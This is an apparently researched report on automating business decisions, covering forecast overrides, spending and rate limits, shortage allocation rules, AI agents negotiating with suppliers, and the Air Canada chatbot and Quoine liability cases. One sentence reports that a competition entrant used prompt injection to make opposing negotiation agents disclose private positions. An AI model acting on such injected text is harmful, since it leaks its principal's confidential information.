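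The researchers used past orders, which planners had reviewed under the old system. Planners may behave differently once they see only orders that a model has selected. They might read more carefully, because a larger share of those orders need attention. They might also feel obliged to change something. Hoberg advises firms to automate gradually and to start by working out how to measure what human intervention adds, which is sensible because the method depends heavily on that measurement.

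A firm can also use past corrections to improve its software's recommendations. Imdahl's slides summarise a field experiment by Sun, Zhang and colleagues in warehouse packing, where workers switched the box size the software prescribed in 5.8% of decisions. About three quarters of the switches were to a larger box, and switching increased packing time by half. The researchers predicted which orders workers would switch and prescribed the larger box for those orders from the start. Workers then switched much less often, which saved an estimated $2.6 million. If many corrections follow a pattern like this, the firm may not need a person to keep making them.

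### What overrides add and take away

Planners at other companies also make many changes that don't help. For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies, where software produced a demand forecast and planners could adjust it. Adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often made the forecast worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

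An earlier version, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), describes the four companies. Three were manufacturers (of pharmaceuticals, food and household products) that forecast monthly and adjusted between 61% and 92% of their forecasts. The fourth was a retailer that forecast weekly and adjusted 14% of the forecasts in one product group and 8% in another. Staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales usually agreed the changes in a meeting.

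The researchers checked how often planners had at least moved the forecast in the right direction. In the table, a "small" adjustment is below the median size for that direction and organisation.

| Adjustment | Right direction, manufacturers | Right direction, retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Small, upward | 55% | 36% |
| Large, upward | 74% | 61% |
| Small, downward | 63% | 77% |
| Large, downward | 79% | 82% |

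The retailer's small upward adjustments were in the wrong direction more than half the time. Even an adjustment in the right direction can go too far. When manufacturers adjusted a forecast downwards, the average error fell from 46.9% to 26.6%. When they adjusted upwards, it rose from 29.1% to 39.6%, although the median error fell slightly. This suggests that the typical upward adjustment did little harm, but some overshot badly. Fildes and colleagues blame optimism, which is plausible when the people who have to sell the product are in the meeting.

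*Forecasting* (2020), a later review of the field, cites other studies that found the same main pattern. In a British pharmaceutical company that Fildes and Goodwin studied in 2021, large downward changes to forecasts helped, while upward changes, especially small ones, reduced accuracy on average. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) notes that managers there also adjusted forecasts because colleagues liked smooth-looking lines. A firm with similar results could reasonably ignore small upward changes or require a reason for them.

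These studies measure accuracy, not profit. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, where merchants could override the decisions of a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. The overrides increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing, but reduced it for mature and declining products.

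A later experiment at an American car-parts chain had a different result. Kesavan and colleagues (2025), whose work appears in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, found that profits rose by an average of 4.92% when people could adjust the forecasts used by an inventory algorithm. The gains were greatest for products with high margins, little historical data or large suppliers. The results may differ because merchants in the first experiment replaced the tool's decision, whereas people in the second supplied information and the algorithm still calculated how much to stock. This explanation is only a guess, but if it is right, a firm that stops people overriding a system should consider still letting them add what they know to its inputs.

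The largest of the field studies, *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024), reports two randomised experiments at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer where three of the four researchers worked. Algorithms set the discount on most products, and category managers could override it with a deeper one. Overridden prices made up about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

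The first experiment covered almost 33,000 products in 12 countries and only the half of managers' price overrides that a simple prediction ranked lowest. The prediction compared the expected profit margin at the algorithm's price with the margin at the manager's price. For 15 days, the researchers blocked these overrides on a random subset of the products without telling the managers. Prices rose by 30%, revenue fell by 60% and profit rose by 237%. The profit figure needs some care because comparison profits were positive in one half of the sample and negative in the other, and a small total can inflate a percentage change.

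The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and this time the researchers blocked every override in the treatment group. Among products that managers had tried to reprice, prices rose by 14% and revenue fell by 38%, but profit did not change significantly. Blocking the overrides with above-median predictions reduced profit. So the company would gain nothing from removing its managers' discretion, but could gain from blocking their worst decisions. Managers often cut prices to clear stock, so counting what the unsold clothes would fetch at the end of the season might change the comparison, but neither experiment lasted long enough to measure this.

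The managers struggled partly with scale, setting one discount for a product in every country while the algorithm could vary it. But they also followed fashion trends that had not yet reached the sales data. *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*, a dissertation that models how salespeople set prices, concludes that the model prices better in most cases, while people do better on uncommon products and unfamiliar clients. In the car-parts studies, too, people helped with products that had growing sales or little history. Low-impact decisions are easiest to automate when the firm has made many similar ones before, so a cheap order for a new product may need a planner's attention more than an expensive order for an old one.

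Some researchers now want software to make the adjustments too. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that revises a statistical forecast using a limited set of actions, each backed by evidence. *JudgeCast* (2026), a system that adjusts forecasts in light of outside conditions, made some familiar mistakes on one dataset, such as moving a forecast in the wrong direction or changing one that was already close to the truth. A firm that replaces planners with such a system would still need to check whether the adjustments improve its forecasts.

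### How small decisions add up

All of these methods judge decisions one at a time, but a decision that is harmless by itself may do harm when it is repeated 10,000 times. Suppose that software sets 10,000 prices a day, that 1% of them are wrong, and that each wrong price costs the firm $5. If the errors are spread evenly over time, the firm loses about $500 every day. If the software instead gets every price right for 99 days and every price wrong on the hundredth, the error rate and the average daily loss are the same, but the firm loses $50,000 in one day.

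The cost rule for a single approval uses only the chance of an error and the loss from one, so it gives the same result whether or not errors have a common cause. Different people's errors are often unrelated. One buyer may misread an invoice while another is distracted. Software, however, applies the same faulty rule or bad data to every case it processes.

A pricing error that would be minor on one product can cause large losses when software repeats it across many. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's *Believing in Analytics* mentions pricing software that tracked competitors and put thousands of products on sale for £0.01. Many small vendors lost money, in some cases up to £100,000.

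The wholesaler that orders printer paper automatically could suffer in the same way. A manager there has pre-approved any reorder below £10,000. If a failed update showed every shelf as empty, the software might place a £7,200 order for each of 500 products in one morning. Every order would comply with the rule, but together they would commit the firm to £3.6 million.

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million through small automated orders on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described what happened in an order of October 2013. Knight had put new code on the servers that routed its customers' orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight. On that server, incoming orders activated a function that Knight had stopped using years earlier. The function should have divided each order into smaller ones and stopped once it had filled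 the total, but Knight had since moved the code that kept count, so the server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 small customer orders.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but the company had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made the problem worse. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders.

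### Limits on the total and on the rate

A firm that automates low-impact decisions therefore needs to limit their combined effect as well as the effect of each one. If the wholesaler's software normally spends £40,000 a day on unreviewed orders, the firm might cap that spending at £80,000. In the empty-shelves case, the software would have to stop after 11 orders, worth £79,200, and the firm would stay in business, though it would have to explain itself to its suppliers.

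Such a limit has to cover every agent that spends from the same budget, since ten agents with £80,000 each can spend £800,000. It should also count gross rather than net amounts. When Knight's router stopped, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, so a limit on the net position would have counted only $350 million, about a twentieth of the combined total. Separate software should enforce the limit before each action goes ahead, because a faulty system's record of its own spending may also be wrong.

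Limiting how many actions an AI agent can take per minute gives people time to notice mistakes before the losses grow large. The loss is roughly the number of wrong actions per minute, multiplied by the loss from each and by the minutes staff take to stop them. If an agent sends 50 wrong orders a minute, each wrong order costs £200 and staff need half an hour to stop it, the firm loses £300,000. With a limit of two orders a minute, it would lose at most £12,000. Few warehouses need to order basic supplies such as printer paper faster than that. The limit has to be high enough for the busiest legitimate day, or staff will soon learn to switch it off.

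Limits on individual actions still help, because they make each error smaller. Zalando restricts how far its algorithm can change a price each week and how deep a discount it can set. But a 10% cap on weekly changes wouldn't stop the software from cutting 100,000 prices by 10% on the same afternoon. To prevent that, a firm must also limit how many prices can change at once, or the total revenue at stake.

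When the system reaches a limit, it should stop without waiting for anyone to find the cause. Knight's staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading, and their repair spread the fault. An automatic stop can also respond to warning signs that appear before money is lost, such as a price below cost, an order five times the usual size, or twice as many orders as on the same day last week.

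The firm has to decide in advance what "stop" means. A broker can stop trading for its own account, but a wholesaler that stops ordering will run out of stock. The wholesaler might let the software repeat last week's quantities for essential products, within a lower spending limit, and pass everything else to a buyer. If the stop sends 500 orders to one buyer at once, she will need to know what went wrong before she can judge any of them.

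These controls are poor at detecting a slow decline. If the software begins to order 3% too much of everything, it may never reach a limit. To catch this, the firm needs to review a random sample of completed decisions. If 1% of decisions are wrong, a sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. A reviewer who recognises only half of the errors would need to check about 600 for the same chance of finding one. She also needs to know how the orders turned out, which may take months for a slow-moving product.

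## Why do decisions that affect several parties keep people involved?

A firm that orders too much printer paper mostly wastes its own money, so it can decide how many mistakes to accept. When a factory runs short of stock or a supplier's contract comes up for renewal, one party's gain may be another's loss. Firms tend to leave these decisions to people, even where software could calculate an answer in a second. Some of their reasons are much better arguments than others for asking a person every time.

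### A shortage with three customers

Suppose a maker of air conditioners has 100 units and orders for 150. A hotel chain wants 60, a hospital wants 50 and a builder wants 40. The maker earns $300 a unit from the hotel chain, $250 from the builder and $200 from the hospital, which negotiated a discount. The maker promised a delivery date to the hospital first, then to the builder, then to the hotel chain.

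| Rule | Hotel chain (wants 60) | Hospital (wants 50) | Builder (wants 40) | Maker's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest margin first | 60 | 0 | 40 | $28,000 |
| Earliest promise first | 10 | 50 | 40 | $23,000 |
| Pro rata (in proportion to the orders) | 40 | 33 | 27 | $25,350 |

If the maker serves the highest margin first, the hospital gets nothing. If it honours the earliest promise first, the hotel chain gets only 10 of its 60 units. Sharing the units pro rata looks fairer, but it may hurt the builder most, because he needs all 40 of his units to finish a block of flats and won't be paid for a block with only 27.

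Software can compute all three rows, but it doesn't have the authority to choose among them. The maker would give up $5,000 by keeping its promises in order instead of serving the highest margin first, and somebody has to decide whether to do that.

### No agreed way to compare losses

Economists call this a claims problem or a bankruptcy problem: how to divide something among people whose claims add up to more than there is. Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026), in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, trace it back to the Talmud. Write E for the amount available, c for one party's claim and C for the total of all claims. Three common rules are then:

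- Pro rata gives each party (c / C) × E.
- Equal awards gives each party the same amount α, or its whole claim if that is smaller.
- Equal losses gives each party its claim minus the same amount β, or nothing if its claim is smaller than β.

α and β take the values that make the shares add up to E. In the shortage, α is 33⅓, so each customer gets about 33 units. β is 16⅔, which gives the hotel chain about 43 units, the hospital 33 and the builder 23. Serving customers in a fixed order, whether by margin or by date of promise, is a fourth kind of rule. *Stable partitions for proportional generalized claims problems* (2023) lists it as "sequential priority".

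Researchers usually judge these rules by the principles they satisfy, which *Historical claims problems* (2025) describes as ethical or operational. One is that parties with equal claims should receive equal amounts. Another is that if every claim and the amount available double, every share should double too. The pro rata, equal awards and equal losses rules satisfy both principles, so neither would help the maker choose among them.

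More data wouldn't settle the question either. Suppose the maker learned that each missing unit would cost the hospital $900 in rented coolers and the hotel chain $400 in refunds. It could then minimise the total cost to its customers, but it would first have to decide that a dollar matters equally to both, and that a patient's discomfort counts only to the extent that it costs the hospital money.

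This is a good reason to involve people the first time a shortage occurs, but a weaker one by the hundredth time. If the maker's directors have decided that hospitals come first, software can apply that decision until they change it.

### Information that only the parties have

The maker's system records the builder's order for 40 units, but not that 27 would be useless to him. Companies also leave a lot out of their own systems. TechRadar's opinion piece *AI agents shouldn’t run your supply chain* gives the example of a firm that tolerates a late supplier because the two are in a sensitive negotiation. The writer, a director at the tracking-tag maker Wiliot, recommends more sensors, but sensors would not detect that negotiation.

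If the maker asked its customers what they need, they would have a reason to exaggerate. If the hotel chain said it needed 90 units, a pro rata split would give it 50 instead of 40. The hospital's share would drop from 33 to 28 and the builder's from 27 to 22.

Zumer and colleagues point out that the usual division rules all reward larger claims, and they calculate what costs would keep claimants honest. In their model, every unit claimed has a cost, and a false unit costs at least as much as a true one. Under pro rata division, claimants always do best by being honest only if proving a true claim costs nothing and a false claim costs at least its full value. A less familiar rule, which combines equal awards with equal losses, has looser requirements. With three claimants, it keeps them honest if proving a true unit costs no more than a third of the unit's value and claiming a false one costs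 at least two thirds.

The maker could ask for building plans or charge for cancelled orders, but its customers would have to accept those terms before the shortage. The calculation also assumes that the customers know what they need and care only about their own share.

Bargaining can also bring out private information, and AI agents can do it fairly well. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine language models. Only the buyer knew what demand would be. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the largest possible joint gain, before any cost of delay. However, they took 2.98 rounds on average, where theory predicted 1.25. With a charge for delay, this slowness cost them between 21% and 34% of the possible gain.

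In Liang and Xu's study, the weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one of the parties in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest models. Liang and Xu left out human sign-off to see how the agents bargained unaided. Their remedy for the weaker models is an automatic check on whether each contract is profitable.

Private information alone is therefore not enough to require a human approver. But Liang and Xu gave their agents the profit formulas and the probability of each level of demand. The builder's agent would be much less useful if the builder forgot to tell it about the flats.

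An agent that has its owner's confidential information may also reveal it. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes a competition, led by MIT researchers, with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. One successful entrant used prompt injection, which means inserting instructions into text that another system will read, to get its opponents to reveal their private positions.

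### Authority over other people's losses

The hotel chain's account manager can give up some of the chain's units, but she can't take units from the hospital's account. If she sets up an agent to deal with shortages, it has no more authority than she does, even if its log-in lets it change every order in the system.

The managers can agree among themselves, or someone senior to them all can decide. Outside the firm, nobody has that seniority. The maker can choose where to send its stock, but it can't decide on the hospital's behalf that a late delivery is acceptable. (Whether its promise to the hospital is legally binding is a separate question.)

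Lack of authority is a stronger reason to keep people involved than lack of information, because a more capable model would still lack authority. But people can consent in advance. For example, account managers could all agree in January how to divide any shortage in July.

Firms that let AI agents negotiate for them would need to be careful about what they were delegating. When both sides in Liang and Xu's experiment used models from the same company, the buyer took an average of 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The prompts also specified how costly delay would be to each side. These settings accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that Liang and Xu could attribute to their design. An employee who chooses the model and writes the prompt may therefore be deciding how two firms divide their profits, even though nobody assigned that decision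 to the employee.

### Errors that reach other teams

A mistake in one team's order becomes part of the next team's plan. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) studies this with the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order from the next stage up. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and deliveries typically take two weeks. Small changes in demand tend to cause large swings at the factory.

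The researchers gave all four jobs to AI agents. In the best arrangement, the agents' costs were as much as 80% lower than those of student teams who played under the same conditions. But results varied widely between identical runs. Over 30 runs with GPT-5 mini, the average cost was 3,927 and the highest was 8,644.

Long and colleagues kept customer demand the same in every run of their best model, Qwen-3 4B, to see where the instability came from. The retailer's orders barely differed between runs, but the distributor's and factory's orders differed widely, and the differences grew over the weeks. Asking the model for each decision 100 times and taking the most common answer didn't help.

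The spread of errors is a poor argument for having a person approve orders at each of the four stages, because the students had people at every stage and did worse. Much of the difficulty comes from each player seeing only a small part of the chain. When another agent told GPT-5 mini's four players what customers were buying that week, costs fell by about 18%. A fixed budget that orders could not exceed cut them by 25%. These results support sharing information and setting firm limits, and perhaps making someone responsible for the whole chain.

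### Someone to answer for the decision

If the hospital gets no air conditioners, its manager will want to speak to someone who can explain why and do something about it. Revilla and Saenz (2025) note in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* that when an AI tool wrongly assesses a supplier, the company is responsible, not the software. They advise companies to set out procedures for review and redress.

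The person who answers the losing party doesn't have to be the one who approved the decision. A manager who signed 40 allocations that morning may remember nothing about the hospital's. A colleague who can look up the record and release units from the next batch would be more useful. The law gives some people affected by automated decisions a right to more than this, but in ordinary trade the losing party mostly needs an explanation and a remedy, which a firm can provide after the decision.

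A remedy after the fact may come too late if the loss can't be repaired. If the hospital has to close a ward in a heatwave, a delivery the following week does little to make up for it. The need for someone to answer for the decision therefore supports prior approval mainly where the action is hard to reverse.

### What joint approval costs

Suppose the maker requires its sales, production and finance managers to approve every allocation. Each answers within four hours with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all three answer in time is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If the maker has 200 shortages a month, about 54 of the decisions will take longer than four hours. With five approvers, the chance falls to 59%. For all three managers to answer within four hours 90% of the time, each would have to do so about 96.5% of the time.

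Managers in the same firm aren't really independent. If a weekly meeting causes all their delays, they will all be late together, and the chance that they are all on time could be as high as 90%. If they are never late on the same occasion, that chance falls to 70%.

The managers may also reject good plans. If each of the three independently rejects 5% of them, only 86% will be approved. At the invoice clerk's rates of $2 for time and $1 for delay, three reviewers cost at least $7. If together they catch no more errors than the clerk would alone, the smallest loss that justifies review rises from $300 to $700.

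The maker could give one senior manager authority over all three departments, which would bring the figure back up to 90%, but she would probably know less about each customer. Alternatively, the three managers could meet once and agree on a rule.

### Walmart's negotiations with small suppliers

Decisions that involve several parties don't always need human approval. Walmart, for example, has thousands of small suppliers whose contracts are not worth a buyer's time. It used to offer many of them standard terms without negotiating, but now it negotiates with some of them through a chatbot made by a company called Pactum.

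Walmart tested the software for three months in Canada. Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot*, which summarises a 2022 Harvard Business Review article, lists the participants as 89 suppliers, five buyers, Pactum, and representatives of Walmart Canada's finance, treasury and legal departments. The contracts were for things Walmart uses but doesn't sell, such as shopping carts and fleet services.

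The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers, against a target of 20%. The summary also mentions 100 invited suppliers, so 64% could mean 57 or 64 agreements, both far above the target. Negotiations took 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending involved and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days.

The agreement rate later rose to 68%. According to the Association for Supply Chain Management's *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart*, Walmart had by then extended the system to the United States, Chile and South Africa. It also used the chatbot with some medium-sized suppliers, for transport rates and some goods that it resells.

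The software can make only certain concessions, which ASCM lists as payment, termination and the expansion of a supplier's business with Walmart. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* describes how such chatbots work at Walmart, Maersk and elsewhere. Before talks begin, buyers and the heads of business units choose the suppliers and define the acceptable trade-offs. They might pay a supplier earlier in return for a discount, give 60 days' written notice of termination instead of keeping the right to end the contract whenever they like, or offer the supplier a chance to sell more products. The buyer then steps out, and the chatbot presents the alternatives to a person who represents the supplier.

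In 2021, Pactum's staff similarly questioned each client about its targets, trade-offs and "red lines" (Kahn, 2021, *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions*).

Most of the figures come from people with an interest in the project. Michael DeWitt, then Walmart's vice president for strategic sourcing, co-wrote the Harvard Business Review article. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* attributes a later figure of 3% average savings to Pactum, while MIT Sloan Management Review gives 7% to 10% for Walmart. Different contracts and dates may explain some of the gap, but no single one of these numbers deserves much weight. The 64% is more believable as a sign that small suppliers will deal with a chatbot, because Walmart probably could not miscount signed agreements by much.

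Suppliers seem to have liked the system. In follow-up surveys, 83% liked being able to make a counteroffer. Fox Business, citing Bloomberg, reported that about three quarters preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator. Their preference may reflect the attention they had previously received from Walmart's buyers as much as the chatbot itself. However, Youngdahl, Patel and colleagues mention difficulty maintaining relationships with suppliers in their teaching case on the Walmart and Maersk pilots.

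Walmart has continued to use AI to negotiate with suppliers. Revilla and Saenz report that its AI negotiates replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval. In June 2026, Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* reported Pactum's claim that Walmart had used Pactum's bots to extend payment terms across thousands of suppliers.

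### Why Maersk kept a final approval

The Danish shipping company Maersk uses AI to negotiate for freight services, but a human expert approves the final agreement. Revilla and Saenz call this arrangement "semi-autonomous". In this report's terms, it has a human in the loop, whereas Walmart's replenishment deals are lights-out on Walmart's side.

The contrast is less clear in MIT Sloan Management Review, whose description of buyers stepping out also covers Maersk's chatbot. Maersk used the chatbot mainly for inland transport, in places with too little traffic to justify an auction. Maersk chose a supplier for a region in advance, and the chatbot negotiated when the company needed the service. So a person had made one of the main decisions before the negotiation started, whether or not anyone approved the result.

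Maersk may have good reason to be more careful with some of its contracts, because a missing lorry can delay a container that belongs to someone else, while a late shopping cart inconveniences a store. But we can't judge from this comparison whether the final approval is worthwhile without knowing how often Maersk's experts reject an agreement and whether they are right. Maersk is also not a neutral customer, since *Can AI Negotiate The Best Freight Rates?* (Pulley, 2022) reported that Maersk's investment arm put money into Pactum.

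### Approval given once, as limits

The software in Walmart's case still relied on both parties' approval. Walmart's people gave theirs by setting limits before the negotiations began, and each supplier gave its own by accepting a deal.

Suppose the treasury department allows the chatbot to pay a supplier 20 days sooner if the supplier cuts its price by at least 1%. On a $100,000 contract, a 1% discount saves $1,000, while paying early costs about $440 if Walmart's cost of capital is 8% a year. By agreeing to this rule, treasury and the buyers have settled how much one department can lose for the other to gain. The air-conditioner maker had no such agreement about trade-offs among its three customers.

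With limits, each department approves the terms once and has to look again only when it wants to change them. If finance, treasury and legal instead had to approve each negotiation, the pilot's 89 would need 267 approvals. Negotiating with 2,000 suppliers at once, which Pactum has said its software can do, would need 6,000.

Walmart's contracts also avoid some of the other problems. A supplier that knows something Walmart doesn't can use that knowledge in a counteroffer. The contracts are small and mostly separate, so a bad deal on shopping carts is unlikely to disrupt anyone's production schedule.

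Most importantly, a supplier can say no. About a third did not reach agreement, and presumably most of those kept their existing terms. In the shortage, at least one of the three customers has to go short. Walmart's experience is therefore better evidence about trades that can benefit both sides than about dividing a loss.

A small supplier may have little freedom to refuse if Walmart is its biggest customer. ASCM raises the concern that less flexible terms may be unfair to suppliers. If suppliers also start using agents, no person will be left in the negotiation, and both sides will depend on preset limits and the software that enforces them. The loss-making contracts in Liang and Xu's experiment suggest that telling an agent to make a profit isn't enough.

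### Auctions and published rules

Online auctions are a harder test of this idea because most participants lose. As many as 150 suppliers have bid in some Walmart auctions, which ran for several rounds over about two hours. Maersk had held more than 10,000 online auctions by June 2023, according to MIT Sloan Management Review.

Before bidding starts at Walmart, the heads of business units decide how much weight to give cost, quality, service, security and sustainability. Buyers check which suppliers can do the work, train those suppliers and explain how Walmart will choose the winner. The bidding software then uses the agreed weights to rank the offers, and suppliers can see their own rank.

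The weights can decide the result. Suppose the current supplier scores 90 for quality and 60 for price, while a challenger scores 70 and 90. If quality and price count equally, the challenger wins by 80 points to 75. If quality counts for 70%, the current supplier wins by 81 to 76. Whoever sets the weights makes the difficult comparison in advance, so little is left for anyone to approve once the bids are in.

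Walmart and Maersk don't allow further negotiation after an auction, so a supplier that loses can't win the contract back by offering a big discount the next day. Human discretion at that stage would make the process less fair, since new bidders already suspect that buyers use auctions only to get a better price from the current supplier. The auctions fit the idea of approval in advance rather well, because suppliers agree to take part and know the criteria before they bid.

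Getting the other parties to agree can take human effort. Grupo Herdez, a Mexican food company, had bought from some of its suppliers for 40 years or more. Its procurement managers went to those suppliers' senior leaders to explain why the company needed auctions.

The air-conditioner maker could do something similar by publishing a rule. Its terms of sale might state that it will divide any shortage pro rata, which is already the most common rule in practice. Customers who disliked the rule could order from someone else. In a shortage, software could then divide the stock without anyone reviewing each case.

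Bankruptcy works partly this way, with a known rule for dividing what is left. But Zumer and colleagues note that legal systems also demand evidence for claims, investigate it and punish fraud. A published rule may remove the need for a person to approve each division but still leave people plenty of work checking the claims and evidence.

### Cases nobody foresaw

The usual reply is that a rule works only for the situations its authors had in mind. In the shortage, for example, a pro rata split gives the hotel chain 40 units, the hospital 33 and the builder 27, which are no use to him. A manager who called all three might learn that the builder could wait a week for a full delivery of 40. She could then give 17 of his units to the hospital and 10 to the hotel chain, bringing both to 50. The hospital's order would be complete, and the builder would be no worse off.

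Software could make those calls too, and a capable agent might come up with the exchange without prompting. But the builder is entitled to 27 units under the published rule, so the agent would need his consent to do anything else. It would also need the maker's permission to depart from the rule.

This is a strong objection to following a rule blindly, but it doesn't justify having a person approve every allocation. The maker could tell each customer its share and allow four hours for objections. If customers objected to 5% of 200 shortages a month, a manager would review 10 cases, while the three-manager arrangement would need 600 approvals. This relies on customers to notice what the system can't see, which they are well placed to do if somebody reads the message in time.

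The exceptions need limits too. If the maker gave more units to every customer that complained, they would all complain, for the same reason that the hotel chain might ask for 90 units when it needs 60. An exception is safe if every affected customer agrees to it, as in the exchange with the builder, because then nobody has to decide for anyone else. But if the hospital says that its patients are at risk and asks for units that would otherwise go to another customer, someone with authority over all three orders has to judge whether the claim is true and whether it justifies breaking the rule.

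## Who is bound when an AI makes a promise to a customer?

A firm can usually correct an internal decision without asking anyone. If the wholesaler orders too much printer paper, it can store the extra boxes or sell them cheaply. But if it promises a customer 50 boxes by Thursday, and the customer turns down another supplier as a result, the wholesaler can't undo the promise alone. It has to keep the promise, persuade the customer to release it, or compensate the customer. The promise becomes hard to reverse once the customer relies on it, which may be a minute after the message goes out.

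In two much-discussed cases, a firm tried to escape the consequences of what software had told or sold a customer. Both firms lost.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died in Ontario, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. According to the reply, a passenger who had "already travelled" could still get the reduced rate by sending in a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel.

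Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the reduction within a week. Airline staff refused it. In February 2023 one of them admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was one click away, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. Air Canada's defence based on its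 contract terms failed because it did not give the tribunal a copy of them.

Moffatt won by proving negligent misrepresentation, which required a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Rivers did not find that the chatbot had changed the airline's fare rules or agreed a new contract. A firm therefore can't protect itself just by denying its chatbot the power to make contracts, because it can still be liable for misleading information given carelessly.

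The damages were C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what Rivers calculated the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. (Rivers seems to have made two slips of C$10, both in the airline's favour. His own figures give damages of C$670.88.)

Lawyers disagree about how much weight the decision deserves. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls it a milestone, though an incremental one, since earlier law had dealt with pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, warned fellow academics that it was a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and a company that submitted its contract terms as evidence might do better. But the main finding, that a firm is responsible for its own website, does not depend on the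 technology.

The case also shows that human approval has to come before the AI's answer reaches the customer. Air Canada had staff who decided on refunds, and they applied the published policy correctly. But they reviewed Moffatt's request after the chatbot had already told him something different, so their review could no longer prevent the loss.

### Quoine v. B2C2

In the Singapore case, both sides used software. B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange with a program that made offers automatically. A fault in the exchange's software led to trades at about 250 times the market rate, in B2C2's favour. Quoine reversed the trades without B2C2's consent. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that four of the five judges held Quoine liable for doing so. They upheld the finding that Quoine had breached its contract,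 despite what RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* (2021) calls a "catastrophic error in logic" in Quoine's software.

In the Singapore Court of Appeal case *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. This doctrine can sometimes let a party escape a contract if it was wrong about a fundamental term and the other party knew about the mistake. No person at either company had looked at these prices before the programs traded, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

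The majority looked to the programmer's knowledge. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the defence of unilateral mistake works if the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the program's offer, and acted to take advantage of that. The court considers the programmer's knowledge from the time of programming until the contract is formed. The majority found that B2C2 had not contemplated any such situation.

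According to *Algorithmic contracts*, the dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, thought a court could set the contract aside if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would see that something had gone fundamentally wrong.

The two tests can lead to opposite results. Suppose a fault makes the wholesaler's software offer its £7,200 paper order for £28.80, one 250th of the price, and a customer's purchasing program accepts. Under Mance's test, the wholesaler would almost certainly not have to supply the paper at that price. Under the majority's test, it might have to, unless the customer's programmer had foreseen such a mistake and set out to exploit it. Mance's test seems fairer in this example, but the majority's gives traders more confidence that a completed trade will stand.

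*Algorithmic contracts* notes that, under the majority's test, the mistake defence also applies if the program's user realises before the contract is made that the other side may be mistaken, and leaves the program running to exploit it. A customer with a person monitoring the program could therefore lose a bargain that a lights-out customer would keep, if that person suspected the price was a mistake and let the program continue in order to profit from it.

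### The law of automated contracts

International rules for simpler automated systems are about twenty years old. Connolly and Ravindra describe a draft United Nations convention, prepared by the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) and due for approval in 2005, with separate articles on automated message systems and on errors in electronic communications. In July 2024, UNCITRAL adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which also covers AI. A model law is a template that binds nobody until a country enacts it, but more than 100 jurisdictions have enacted UNCITRAL's earlier texts on electronic commerce (UN Information Service, 2024).

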